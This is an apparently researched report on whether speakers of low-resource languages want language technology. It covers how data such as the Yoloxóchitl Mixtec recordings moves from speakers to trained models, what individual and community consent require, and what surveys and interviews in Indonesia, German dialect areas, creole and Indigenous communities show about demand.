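# Do Speakers of Low-Resource Languages Want Language Technology, and What Consent Does Collecting Their Data Require?

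## What are low-resource languages, and what does language technology need from their speakers?

A low-resource language is one with too little usable text or speech to train good language technology, however many people speak it. Language technology is software that processes language, such as machine translation, speech recognition or a spellchecker, and natural language processing (NLP) is the research field that builds it. Most of this software learns from examples, so it works well only in the few languages that have a great many of them. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the data, models, tests, grammars and dictionaries that exist for each. About 74% scored below 10, including 3,609 that scored 0. Researchers, companies and governments are now collecting text and recordings in languages that lack them. All of this data originally comes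 from speakers, though the collectors do not always deal with them directly.

### One label for very different languages

A language is called "low-resource" when little data exists for it, whatever the reason. Liu, Hatcher and colleagues (2022), in *Not always about you*, point out that the label covers both Finnish, which millions of people use for everything, and Seneca, an Indigenous language of North America with only a handful of fluent speakers. Anyone who needs more Finnish data can record it, but a community like Seneca's has very few people to record, and most of them are elders already busy keeping the language going.

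Liu and colleagues found 163 languages in the abstracts of NLP papers that use the label "low-resource". Of these, 61% were widely spoken and well supported, such as Bengali and Danish, and only 15% had few speakers and little support. Massoud and Ahmadi, working from a larger set of papers, found the label applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. Some of the scarcity comes from how data is classified. Malay has roughly 250 million speakers on the broadest count but scores just 24 in Massoud and Ahmadi's index, largely because researchers put most data from the Malay group of varieties under the code for Indonesian. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their populations would predict because institutions and speakers have worked on them for years.

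Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) used a finer scale in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorting languages into six classes by how much annotated and unannotated data each has. Because the scale measures only data, it puts Mixtec, with around half a million speakers across its varieties, in the same class as Juruna, a Brazilian language with fewer than 300, as Liu and colleagues complain. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers to see what researchers mean by "low-resource" and found that they mix four things: political and economic neglect, a shortage of people and devices, a shortage of data and tools, and how much say speakers have in what gets built.

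An endangered language is one that fewer and fewer parents are passing on to their children. Many low-resource languages are not endangered. Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000 speakers, while Cherokee, which is endangered, has about 2,000. Nigatu and colleagues note that both are in the same data class and that Cherokee has better digital support.

An unwritten language may be healthy. *Modeling Language Variation and Universals* (2018) cites older figures, from 2016, in which 34% of the world's languages were in vigorous use without a writing system. A separate group of about the same size was threatened or worse. "Indigenous" describes a people who lived in a place before its colonisers or its present state arrived. Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia, is Indigenous and short of data, but the language catalogue Ethnologue classes it as stable.

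### What the tools do and what they learn from

Machine translation turns text in one language into text in another, and learns mainly from sentences paired with their translations. Speech recognition turns speech into text, and learns from recordings paired with transcripts. Speech synthesis reads text aloud in an artificial voice modeled on real people's voices. A spellchecker flags words that break a spelling standard, so someone has to set the standard first. A search engine finds documents or recordings that match a query. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary prose, using a model trained on enormous amounts of text. A morphological parser, which splits long words into their meaningful parts, is simpler than a chatbot but can be more useful to a teacher.

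Speech recognition illustrates what language technology needs from speakers. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that covers more than 1,600 languages. For part of its training data, Keren and colleagues aimed to collect ten hours of transcribed speech per language, an hour from each of ten native speakers, in some 350 to 400 languages. Speakers answered open questions, such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. Some spoke the language fluently but were less comfortable writing it, so typists produced the transcripts or someone later digitised handwritten notes. Keren and colleagues excluded signed languages and languages with no established writing system because neither is useful for the system. The intended uses include dictation, subtitles and searchable oral history archives.

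How hard it is to collect ten hours of speech depends on the language. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three invented communities and made-up but realistic figures. One, "Elephant", has ten million speakers. It gathers 60 hours from radio stations and a studio in under a year and outsources the transcription online. Another, "Coyote", has a handful of elderly fluent speakers and eight competing spellings. After five years it has 16 hours, only six of them free of English. Elephant's speech recogniser gets fewer than 20% of words wrong, and Coyote's gets just under 40% wrong. Coyote's is still good enough to produce rough drafts for learners to correct.

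Language technology also uses untranscribed recordings and needs people to check its output. Speech models can now learn a good deal from audio that nobody has transcribed, which saves labour but also makes old recordings valuable for training when they once were not. Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that the supply of people with the linguistic and cultural knowledge to check output is now a bottleneck too, and that builders often underpay them or involve them only superficially.

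### Where the data comes from, and who gets asked

Web scraping, in which a program copies text or audio from public websites, is the cheapest way to collect data, but nobody asks the speaker anything. A careful team checks the licence on the page, but that licence comes from the publisher. In *Towards Robust Speech Representation Learning for Thousands of Languages*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a speech model called XEUS on over a million hours of audio, more than 80% of it from two existing collections, one taken from YouTube. Companies also gather public recordings. The web has little material in smaller languages, and Marivate describes early researchers using whatever was available, often religious translations or government proceedings.

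Religious recordings are the main reason that any speech system can cover thousands of languages. Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, assembled speech with matching text in 1,107 languages and speech alone in 3,809. Scripture recordings are long, clear readings of a carefully edited text that is nearly the same in every language, which is why *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) uses them for speech synthesis. A reader or translator will have dealt with the religious organisation when the recording was made, and the later request to train software on the voice goes to that organisation. Chen and colleagues took 6,700 hours of recordings in 4,023 languages from the Global Recordings Network, a source of religious audiobooks. They were scrupulous by the field's standards, since they obtained explicit written permission, removed speakers' names from the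 data and asked users not to try to identify anyone, but the permission came from the network rather than the speakers.

Old archives hold the results of language documentation, which *Understanding the Gap* (Gessler, Palmer and von der Wense, 2025) defines as building a record of a language for purposes such as scientific analysis and revitalisation. Speakers were often asked for permission, but decades ago and for other uses. McCartney's *University of Alaska Fairbanks Oral History Program* describes a collection of over 16,000 recordings, thousands of which have no release agreement. Most existing agreements predate the internet and do not mention putting anything online. The university has spent 13 years going back to narrators, or to the families of those who have died.

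Paid recording requires the collector, or someone the collector hires, to deal with speakers directly. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) obtained informed consent from more than 250 Nigerians and paid each $15 to read about 250 sentences for speech translation research. *Monsoon* (2026) describes a platform for 50 languages that records phone conversations between two people, usually strangers, who are paid, give informed consent, and grant rights for "model training and distribution". Consent to research use sets some limits, whereas distribution passes the recording to people the speaker will never hear of. Speakers may also have little contact with whoever designed the project. In *VAANI* (2026), a large Indian collection, outside vendors recruited speakers with help from local coordinators and checked identity documents to confirm where each speaker lived.

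The best-known example of volunteer crowdsourcing is the Mozilla Foundation's Common Voice, where volunteers supply and curate recordings. Keren and colleagues report that over 170 new language communities joined with funding that Meta supported. Volunteer projects ask the people who come forward whether they agree to contribute, but not other speakers of the same language.

### From a story to a released model

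The recordings of Yoloxóchitl Mixtec, an endangered language of four communities in the Mexican state of Guerrero, have gone the whole way from speakers to released models. (That is the path of the collection. Any one story may have dropped out along it.)

Data collection begins with a person telling a story into a microphone. The recordists were Jonathan Amith, an anthropologist at Gettysburg College in Pennsylvania, and a local team that included Rey Castillo García, a linguist and native speaker from Yoloxóchitl. After the recording, they have the file, and the narrator does not unless someone makes a copy. This is when control of the recording can first pass from the narrator to others. Here it passed partly to a member of the community, which is not always the case.

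The recordings then go to an archive. Amith's *Yoloxochitl, Guerrero, Mexico Mixtec stories and other oral traditions* describes a deposit in the Endangered Languages Archive with narratives on religion, medicine, cooking and folklore. Some of the files also went to the Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America (AILLA) at the University of Texas. AILLA (2009) lists a 13-minute recording made in June 2008 and archived in April 2009. Once the files are deposited, an institution looks after them under terms it has agreed with the depositor, and Amith is the depositor of record.

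The recordings then become a training set. In *End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Amith, Shi and Castillo García describe a main corpus of 99 hours from 32 speakers, all transcribed by Castillo García. They had good reason to use machine learning, since correcting a machine's draft took about nine or ten hours for each hour of audio, compared with an estimated 40 for transcribing from scratch. They also put the corpus on OpenSLR, a website for speech data, where anyone can download it without approaching the community, the linguists or the archive. It is unclear whether downloaders may use the data commercially, because its page, Amith and Castillo García's *Yoloxóchitl-Mixtec*, carries two licences, one that forbids commercial use and one that allows it.

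Those who release data can keep more control over it than this. Kaltepetlahtol's *Tetelancingo Nahuatl* (2025), a set of recordings in another Mexican language, names a steward, bars commercial use and forbids any attempt to clone a speaker's voice.

The last step is training a model on the recordings. In *Yoloxóchitl Mixtec STT*, Meyer (2022) used the OpenSLR data to train a speech recogniser that gets about 49% of words wrong. Two years later, Chen and colleagues trained XEUS on data that included 70 hours of Mixtec, and released the model for others to build on. They acknowledge that someone could use its ability to generate speech to make audio deepfakes. Withdrawing a recording from an archive would not delete the copies on other people's computers or change a model already trained on it.

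Narrators recorded in 2008 cannot have been told about XEUS, which did not exist yet. Amith and colleagues write that in work on endangered languages, applying speech recognition to recordings has been "more of an afterthought than planned at project beginning". So either the consent given at the time of recording has to cover uses that neither side had thought of, or someone has to go back and ask again.

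### Individual consent, community consent and FPIC

Individual consent is one speaker's informed agreement to have their own words or voice recorded and used. FirstVoices' *Informed consent*, guidance from a Canadian platform for Indigenous languages, breaks it into three parts: the recorder presents all the relevant information, the speaker understands it, and the speaker agrees freely. The information covers who will use the recordings, and where, when and how. This standard is hard to meet for recordings intended for open release, because nobody can say who will use them. A sample release form from OFDN, which publishes guidance on recording interviews, instead has the speaker grant "anyone" the right to reuse the work, including in commercial products.

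Community consent is agreement given on behalf of a language community, usually through a council, elders or another recognised body. A language community is the people who speak a language or claim it as their heritage, though who belongs to it is often disputed. The argument for seeking community consent is that a language is shared, so one person who signs a consent form can release a story that a whole village regards as its own.

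Community consent can also conflict with individual consent. Nigatu and colleagues quote a project on Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, that had recorded 24 hours of audio for speech synthesis. Members of the community told the researchers that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died. That left 3.46 hours of recordings, all from one man. Release forms signed by the other speakers before they died would not have resolved the objection, which was to using the voices of the dead.

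Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is consent that a community gives without pressure, before the work starts, and knowing its purposes and risks. Of the five routes, scraping meets none of these three conditions, and an existing archive can no longer meet the timing condition, at least for the original recording. Paid and volunteer projects could meet all three, but consent forms from individual speakers, even well-informed ones, do not amount to community consent.

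We need to find out what speakers of low-resource languages want, including whether they want language technology at all, and who must agree before anyone collects the data to build it.

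## Which tools do speakers say they want in surveys?

Most people who answer surveys about technology for their language want at least some of it, but they disagree about which tools. Indonesians rated search engines and machine translation highest, while speakers of German dialects preferred voice assistants and mostly rejected spellcheckers. The strongest opposition comes from a June 2026 survey at an event of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, where about four times as many people opposed using generative AI to teach Cherokee as supported it. The other surveys ran online and drew heavily on people already interested in their language, so their percentages are a poor guide to what most speakers think.

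### What Indonesians rated highest

Indonesia has more than 700 regional languages alongside Indonesian, the national language. In late 2024, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues surveyed speakers of 70 of these regional languages with an online questionnaire for *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025). They received 861 responses and kept 811 after dropping people who failed attention checks, such as adding one hundred and one hundred.

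Respondents judged six tools for their regional language. For most of the tools they chose between "very important", "important", "not very important" and "not important", and Al Kautsar and colleagues combined the answers into an importance score from 0 to 1:

importance score = (3 × very important + 2 × important + 1 × not very important) / (3 × all answers)

Suppose ten people rate a spellchecker, and four call it very important, three important, two not very important and one not important. Their ratings add up to 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 points out of a possible 30, for a score of 0.67. The score would also be 0.67 if all ten had called it important, so a divided community can get the same score as one that mildly agrees.

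The table shows scores for all respondents and for two smaller groups, which Al Kautsar and colleagues formed using Ethnologue's ratings. Moribund languages are those that parents no longer pass on to their children.

| Tool | All respondents (811) | Speakers of threatened languages (196) | Speakers of moribund languages (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.863 |
| Machine translation | 0.771 | 0.804 | 0.608 |
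| Grammar checker | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.451 |
| Speech synthesis | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.510 |
| Speech recognition | 0.678 | 0.731 | 0.490 |
| Digital assistant | 0.664 | 0.723 | 0.569 |

A tool scores 0.67 if every respondent calls it important, so even the digital assistant did well overall. The bottom four tools' scores are too close for their order to mean much.

Search engines and machine translation, the two highest-rated tools, are harder to compare with the rest because respondents answered different questions about them. For speech tools, grammar checkers and assistants, respondents said how important the tool was "for your needs". For search engines, they said how important the technology was "for regional languages", so someone could rate a Buginese search engine as important without planning to use it. For machine translation, respondents ticked up to five uses that mattered to them.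 Three or more ticks counted as "very important" and one or two as "important", so a person who badly needed one kind of translation scored lower than a person with a mild interest in three.

About 72% of respondents said they wanted translation from regional languages into Indonesian and 53% wanted the reverse, but only 4% wanted foreign languages translated into regional ones. Some of this demand may have been for help with other people's languages, since 88% said they often met speakers of regional languages they could not understand.

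Al Kautsar and colleagues found that 92.6% of respondents were enthusiastic about language technology for their regional language, and that 36.3% had at least some worries about it. They also report that 11% oppose the use of public data to build such tools, but the question was narrower. Respondents read that the technology needs a lot of text and audio, and that researchers might collect public posts from their social media, and then said whether this bothered them. It bothered 95 of the 861: 30 objected to the use of text, 29 to audio and 36 to both. Everyone else had to tick "I do not feel disturbed because the data is publicly available", though that may not have been their reason. The researchers did not ask whether they should seek permission first, or whether a company could use the posts to build something it sells, so the 11% may not include everyone who would object to some form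 of data collection.

### Do speakers lose interest as a language dies?

The threatened group gave every tool a higher score than respondents as a whole did. This group also includes languages that Ethnologue classes as "vigorous", which all generations still speak, so the higher scores may not mean that people want technology more when their language is in danger. Region may matter more than endangerment. Respondents from eastern Indonesia scored digital assistants at 0.737, compared with 0.634 among those from the west, a wider gap than the one between threatened and stable languages. Al Kautsar and colleagues do not separate the effects of region and endangerment.

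The 17 speakers of moribund languages gave much lower scores to everything except search engines. Al Kautsar and colleagues suggest that these speakers understand little about the state of their language and no longer see it as a practical way to communicate. They conclude that developers need to build tools before a language reaches this point, because winning a community's support is much harder afterwards.

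This is a lot to conclude from 17 people. One person switching from "not important" to "very important" would move the group's score by about 0.06. Twelve of the 17 speak Hakka, three speak Banggai and two speak Andio. Hakka is a Chinese language that is not about to disappear outside Indonesia, where most of its tens of millions of speakers live. Hakka speakers in Indonesia may have reasons for not needing local tools, and those may not apply to a village language whose last speakers are all elderly.

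The search engine score also counts against the explanation. If these speakers saw no practical use for their language, they should have rated search low too, but they gave it 0.863. The different wording could explain this, since they may have been thinking of regional languages in general. Both explanations are guesses, because nobody asked the 17 speakers why they answered as they did.

Al Kautsar and colleagues interviewed a government official responsible for revitalising endangered languages. The official gave the example of Beilel, which only five pairs of siblings still understand, and only barely. The official said the community had declined the government's offers of help because they no longer saw a use for Beilel, and they mostly spoke other languages, such as Kabola.

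None of the survey's respondents spoke Beilel, and the account comes from one official on the side that made the offers. The offers were for revitalisation rather than technology, and a family that turns down language classes might still want recordings of its grandparents.

The Beilel families' choice of Kabola doesn't suggest that they have lost interest in local languages. Kabola is a small language of the island of Alor, which Ethnologue also classes as endangered. ANTARA News' *Kantor Bahasa NTT perkuat perlindungan bahasa daerah* lists it among the languages that the provincial language office was adding to its revitalisation programme in 2023. The families may have decided that one endangered language was enough.

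*Membangunkan Bahasa yang Sedang Tidur di Alor* (Yulianti, Handayani and Ferdinandus, 2021) describes revitalisation work on Adang, another language on Alor, in Alaang, a village where only the older generation uses the language. The villagers may not have been keen on the programme, but the fact that it went ahead is evidence against the idea that communities generally turn help away once young people have stopped speaking the language. Finding out why the Beilel families declined would require asking them.

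### Why German dialect speakers reject spellcheckers

Speakers of German dialects have quite different priorities from the Indonesians. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and closely related regional languages over three weeks in autumn 2023. Most spoke a dialect from Germany, and the rest came mainly from Switzerland and Austria. Dialect speakers in these countries usually also speak Standard German, so they can already use most technology without their dialect.

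Voice assistants that understand dialect were the most popular tool, with 71% in favour and 20% against. Speech recognition that turns spoken dialect into written Standard German was wanted by 61%, and 58% wanted it to produce written dialect instead. Search engines that accept dialect, the Indonesians' top choice, had 43% in favour and 43% against. Spellcheckers for dialect were the least popular, with 25% in favour and 59% against.

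Respondents were generally more in favor of software that understands their dialect than software that produces it. Only 48% wanted an assistant that answers in dialect, and 34% wanted a chatbot that does. If an assistant understands dialect, people can talk to it the way they talk at home and repeat themselves if it mishears them. But to answer in dialect, it has to use a particular version, and several respondents worried that it would not be theirs.

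A spellchecker has the same problem, but worse, because it marks every other version as a mistake. Several respondents wanted their spelling to show exactly how people in their area speak, and did not want software changing it to an arbitrary standard. Many others probably felt the same way, since 65% opposed any standard spelling and 70% saw the variety within their dialect as a strength. Two thirds wrote in dialect at least occasionally, most often in text messages, so these views don't simply reflect a lack of interest in writing.

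Blaschke and colleagues worried that language activists would make support for the tools look too high, so they compared the 115 respondents who were involved in preserving their dialect with the 212 who were not. On a scale from 1 (useless) to 5 (useful), activists rated spellcheckers 2.9 on average and the others rated them 2.1. Activists also gave higher ratings to machine translation, speech synthesis, search engines and tools that write or speak dialect, but not to assistants that understand dialect, which averaged 3.7 among activists and 3.8 among the rest. Leaving the activists out lowered support for most tools but barely changed their order, so the order is more trustworthy than the percentages.

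Speakers of Low German, a regional language of northern Germany and the eastern Netherlands, were the exception on spellcheckers, rating them 3.7 on average, compared with 2.1 among other respondents from Germany and Austria and 1.7 among Swiss respondents. Low German is officially recognized as a language, and people have proposed several spelling systems for it. In Switzerland, people generally speak dialect but write Standard German, so they have less use for a dialect spellchecker. About 70% of the Low German respondents were activists, compared with about 30% of the other Germans and Austrians. This may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because activists as a whole were lukewarm about spellcheckers.

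### Earlier surveys of creoles and European minority languages

Creoles are languages that grew out of contact between speakers of several languages, often under slavery or colonial rule. *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (Lent, Ogueji and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey of 37 creole speakers, recruited through Twitter and Reddit, and on conversations with teachers, linguists and other experts. It gives themes rather than percentages, which is sensible with so few people spread over so many languages.

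Speech technology was the most popular choice, partly because people speak many creoles far more than they write them. Creole speakers disagreed about spellcheckers, as German speakers had. Haitian Creole speakers mostly welcomed them, and Haiti has had a language academy since 2014, as part of a push for a written standard. Speakers of Nigerian Pidgin did not want software to restrict how they write.

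Lent and colleagues found that people's interest in tools in their own language depended mostly on how well they knew the local high-prestige language, usually English, French or Portuguese. Few Haitians speak French, so technology in Haitian Creole would make a real difference to them. Nearly all speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin know English well, and both they and experts struggled to think of reasons for separate Pidgin tools. They did want English tools to work better for them, such as navigation software that understands their accent and can pronounce local street names. This demand would not show up in a survey limited to tools in Pidgin.

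People who are fluent in another language may still want tools for their own. Speakers of Louisiana Creole, which is endangered, generally know English, but some respondents wanted machine translation into the creole so that learners would have more to read. The Indonesian respondents had shown almost no interest in translation from foreign languages into their own. A learner could get a lot of practice from a translated news article that someone who grew up speaking the language may not need.

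The largest of these surveys covered four European minority languages. *The DLDP Survey on Digital Use and Usability* (Soria, Quochi and Russo, 2018) analysed 1,301 online responses from the summer of 2016: 516 from speakers of Sardinian, 427 of Basque, 202 of Breton and 156 of Karelian. It concluded that speakers strongly wanted to use their languages online for everything people do in major languages.

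The European Language Equality Network (ELEN), a project partner that has campaigned for these languages, put this more strongly in *Urgent need for digital development of lesser used languages* (2017), saying that speakers want to live every aspect of their lives in their language. Blaschke and colleagues later put a similar statement to German dialect speakers, and only 43% agreed that they would like to use their dialect in all areas of life. The languages differ, and Basque has an official status that no German dialect has, but clearly not all speakers of smaller languages want to use them everywhere.

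Alice Millour's *Getting to Know the Speakers* (2019) collected 1,224 responses about Alsatian, a group of German dialects in eastern France. Millour also surveyed 144 speakers of Mauritian Creole. According to Blaschke and colleagues, more people in these surveys wanted spellcheckers and machine translation than did not, as did more speakers of the four European minority languages. The Alsatian result is surprising because Alsatian is closely related to the Swiss dialects whose speakers disliked spellcheckers most. One possible reason is that Alsatian competes with French, while Swiss dialect speakers lose less by writing in Standard German, which is closely related to their dialects. The surveys cannot confirm this, and they may also have reached different kinds of people.

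Millour wanted, in part, to learn how to get Alsatian speakers to contribute language data. People who want a tool do not always help build it. In *Text Corpora and the Challenge of Newly Written Languages*, Millour and Fort (2020) call participation in their own collection projects "still unsatisfactory".

### Who answers, and what they imagine

All of these surveys used convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could easily reach rather than randomly selected speakers. A large convenience sample can be as skewed as a small one. Al Kautsar and colleagues sent their questionnaire to language teachers, academics, journalists and local language ambassadors. About 83% of respondents had a university degree, and almost all regularly used a computer or smartphone. Soria and colleagues recruited mostly through language associations, and they warn that activists "can't represent average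 speakers".

Online recruitment can leave out the people a tool might help most. *Kreyòl-MT* (2024), a machine translation project for creoles, names people who speak only a creole as its main beneficiaries. Many of them have limited literacy and might benefit more from speech translation than from text. But the survey by Lent and colleagues was only in English and French, so these people could not take part. They might have expressed more demand than the survey found, or asked for different tools.

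Surveys also tend to leave out learners. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a paper on the German dialects of South Tyrol in northern Italy, argues that surveys of attitudes to language technology should include learners and people who do not speak the dialect. Both groups might use software to understand text or speech that speakers already understand. Including them makes a survey's results harder to interpret, though, because fluent speakers could dislike a tool that suits learners.

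Most respondents were also judging tools they had never used in their own language, so they had to imagine them from similar tools in Indonesian or English. Al Kautsar and colleagues found that Google offered no speech synthesis or digital assistant in any Indonesian regional language, and speech recognition only in Javanese and Sundanese. Respondents who had used a digital assistant rated one in their regional language 0.705, compared with 0.509 among those who had not. Trying a tool may help people see its usefulness, or people who like technology may be quicker to try it. Respondents probably imagined software that works well, but early software for a low-resource language often does not.

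People do not always choose tools in their own language, even where these exist. About a third of the Basque speakers surveyed by Soria and colleagues found it easier to use tools in Spanish, partly because Basque software was harder to find and install. Nearly half of the Sardinian speakers did not know that a Sardinian Wikipedia existed, and many preferred the Italian one because it had more information. *Versteasch du mi?* predicts a similar pattern in South Tyrol, where most speakers feel confident enough in Standard German to use it with their devices.

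The answer scales cause a different problem, because they don't separate indifference from objection. Blaschke and colleagues offered a scale from "useful" to "not useful", and they acknowledge that someone who chose "not useful" might find the tool boring or harmful. A developer would make different decisions in each case. If people find a dialect spellchecker boring, they can ignore it and the developer has wasted some money. If they think it would push everyone towards one way of writing, they are affected even if they never install it, because their neighbours or their children's school might. The Indonesian scale has the same weakness, since its lowest answer is "not important" and nobody could say that a tool should not exist.

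It is also unclear whom the tools are supposed to be useful for. Blaschke and colleagues considered asking people whether they would use each tool themselves, but left the question out to keep the survey short. Some of the support may come from people who would never use a tool but think it would be good for their community. That is a good reason to support a tool, but such support is weak evidence of how many people will use it.

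Neither the Indonesian nor the German questionnaire asked who should own the tools or control the data behind them. Respondents who wanted a voice assistant could not say whether they cared if it came from Google, a university or a local language society. The results therefore show how much respondents wanted each tool when its owner was not specified.

### The Cherokee survey

Ownership did come up at the Kituwah Celebration, an Eastern Band of Cherokee event on June 6, 2026. In *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?*, Davin, Dornburg and Francis (2026) report on a survey they handed out there about generative AI, software that produces new text, speech or images on request. The survey was a joint project of the tribe's youth and adult education programme, the Cherokee-language school New Kituwah Academy and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. The 91 respondents included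 elders, Cherokee speakers, other members of the tribe and learners.

Opponents of using generative AI to teach Cherokee outnumbered supporters by about four to one. The most common objection in the written answers was the environmental harm from data centres, which is not specific to Cherokee. Others worried that AI would distort the language and that outside companies would train their products on whatever people typed in. One person pointed out that companies learn from what users give them and then charge a subscription. Another called AI disrespectful when there are real speakers to learn from.

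Some respondents did see benefits, such as more material for learners and help for people with communication impairments. But the concerns came from all age groups, and from people with both a lot of and little experience of generative AI. This makes it hard to explain the opposition by unfamiliarity, although the Indonesian results might suggest that explanation.

This survey has the usual weaknesses of a small convenience sample. People who attend a Cherokee cultural event are probably more committed to the language than other members of the tribe. Yet in the German survey, people committed to their dialect were more favourable to technology than everyone else. Commitment to a language can evidently make people either more or less favourable to technology, so researchers can't correct for activists in a sample by assuming that they always exaggerate demand.

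Davin and colleagues also asked a different question from the earlier surveys. They asked about generative AI in teaching, so the result does not show that respondents would object to a Cherokee keyboard or a searchable dictionary. Mistakes may do the most damage in teaching, because a beginner may learn and repeat an error that a fluent speaker would notice. Cherokee people in North Carolina also speak English, so AI in Cherokee would give them little information that they cannot already get. By the pattern that Lent and colleagues found among creole speakers, demand should therefore be low outside revitalisation, and respondents did not want AI for revitalisation either.

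A minority view was that the tribe could build its own system. One respondent suggested that if the tribe keeps using AI to produce language material, it should use a model that it has trained and runs on its own servers, at a much smaller scale than a Microsoft or Google data centre. This would address the objection to outside companies, and the smaller scale might ease some of the environmental concern, but it would not satisfy people who believe that only humans should teach Cherokee. The published results do not show how many opponents would accept a tribal model, and Davin and colleagues are now looking for people to interview.

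## What do Indigenous speakers ask for when they are interviewed?

Most of the Indigenous teachers and activists whom researchers have questioned want some language technology, usually to teach their language or to deal with hospitals and government offices. *Centering the Speech Community* (Bird and Yibarbuk, 2024) describes the clearest exception. Bird and Yibarbuk worked together for five years among speakers of Kunwinjku, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, and nobody there asked for machine translation. Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist, argues that NLP researchers have misunderstood what most of the world's languages are for. He may well be right about Kunwinjku, but his argument fits larger languages such as Quechua less well. The evidence on both sides comes from small groups, most of whose members already work on their language.

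### Teachers and elders in North America

Liu and colleagues sent an informal questionnaire to 23 language teachers from four endangered-language communities in North America. Five were Master Speakers, fluent community members who teach apprentices through conversation rather than from books. Nearly all the others had learned the language as a second language.

Most of the teachers thought each tool on the list could be useful. Only one rejected learning apps, and three rejected morphological parsers, which split words into their meaningful parts. One teacher, who had lived too far away to rely on classes, had learned to form new words from a dictionary that showed those parts. Four teachers rejected speech recognition and four rejected video processing, but the comments on the two were very different. Teachers liked video because learners could watch an elder's mouth and face. One opponent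 of speech recognition called it "just a way for linguists to secure funding" and complained that it fills archives without creating new speakers.

On the questionnaire, the teachers said whether each technology "could be" useful, which is easy to agree with. The questionnaire also left out machine translation, so the answers don't show whether these teachers wanted it.

Crystal Richardson, a Karuk co-author, had also recorded elders during her own fieldwork. Karuk is a language of northern California with about 25 speakers. In the passages that Liu and colleagues quote, the elders talk about other people, not software. One said that learning from books was "OK", but wanted all the speakers to meet at least once a month so that anyone missing a word could ask the others. Another spoke of sitting alone and thinking about the friends he used to laugh with, who had died. Liu and colleagues write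 that such grief sometimes stops potential Master Speakers from working with linguists or young learners.

Two members of Liu's team then tried to build a tool that teachers of Cayuga would use. Cayuga has about 50 elderly first-language speakers and a growing number of learners. The two first asked community members whether a parser, which splits words into their parts, would help. The community members said yes, because colour-coding the parts of long verbs already worked in class. One researcher split about 50 words a week by hand, and the other trained a model on them. After 262 words, the model scored about 50% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly placed splits. They planned to return to the community when the score reached about 75%, so Liu and colleagues can report that teachers wanted the parser but not whether they used it.

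### Who wants machine translation?

For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), Mager and colleagues asked 22 activists, teachers and community leaders directly about translation. The participants came from peoples of the Americas, including the Nahua, Maya, Quechua and Aymara, whose languages have far more speakers than Karuk or Cayuga. Most of the study was a 12-question online questionnaire, although Mager and colleagues call it an interview study. They then spoke one to one with two people, a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist.

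A strong majority of participants thought machine translation would benefit their language, which surprised Mager and colleagues. Participants suggested using it in hospitals and government offices, and hoped it would support teaching and raise the language's status. Fifteen approved of translating everyday talk, and 14 approved of translating each of three other topics: science and education, culture and traditions, and medicine and health.

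Many participants also saw dangers and worried most about poor translations, especially of cultural concepts. One feared that experts faced with many local variants would try to standardise the language. About 55% would accept the release of an experimental system and 45% would not. Supporters expected a weak system to improve with corrections, while one opponent pointed out that learners would pick up its mistakes.

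Some objections would apply even if translation software were perfect. When asked which topics software should not translate, most participants could not think of any, and the next most common answer concerned religion. One person ruled out anything ceremonial, and another ruled out a healer's sacred songs. Some communities also hold assemblies in their own language partly because outsiders can't follow, and good translation software would take away that privacy.

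Participants disagreed about who should own the data. About 29% of the answers named the community, 21% the speakers who had contributed and 17% the outside research group. Seventeen of the 22 participants said that their community has no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders. But one was wary of universities because their community had trouble accessing recordings that academics and libraries held.

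### Passing on knowledge in Australia and Taiwan

Cooper, Hutchinson and Heldreth (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, interviewed 17 researchers who work in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities on language technology. Only five were Aboriginal and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, so most of what they said about speakers' wishes is second-hand.

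Most interviewees said the communities they work with want technology mainly to pass on their culture through language. Several wanted people to be able to search old recordings more easily. Others asked for work on signed Aboriginal languages, which speech technology doesn't cover. One called apps and websites "disposable" and wanted the underlying data stored in an archival format that would outlast them.

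All 17 interviewees insisted that a project start with something the community needs, and said that an outsider needs a long relationship with the community to find out what that is. Several also encouraged technologists to demonstrate existing tools and let people try them on their own languages. Most survey respondents had to imagine the tools they were rating, and demonstrations would avoid that problem.

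For *The Imagination and Practice of Applying AI Technology*, Suqluman (2026) interviewed teachers, cultural workers and young learners of Truku, an endangered Indigenous language in Taiwan, along with AI developers. Suqluman concludes that AI can speed up the digitisation of Truku, help produce teaching materials and make young people more willing to engage with the language. But most interviewees thought AI could help preserve Truku only alongside face-to-face contact and with the community taking part.

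The thesis also lists unsolved problems, including the shortage of data, the difficulty of standardising Truku and the question of who owns the data. The developers favoured designing and governing the tools jointly with communities. The Truku interviewees responded much more warmly than people at the Cherokee event in North Carolina, where most respondents opposed using generative AI to teach. But the questions differed, because the Truku interviews covered digitisation and materials as well as teaching. People may also welcome AI as a teacher's assistant while rejecting it as the teacher.

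### Bird's argument against treating languages as data

Bird arrived in Arnhem Land, in the far north of Australia, in 2016, hoping to collect a million words of transcribed Kunwinjku and then build the usual tools. He has since come to think this was a mistake, and he developed his reasons over three papers.

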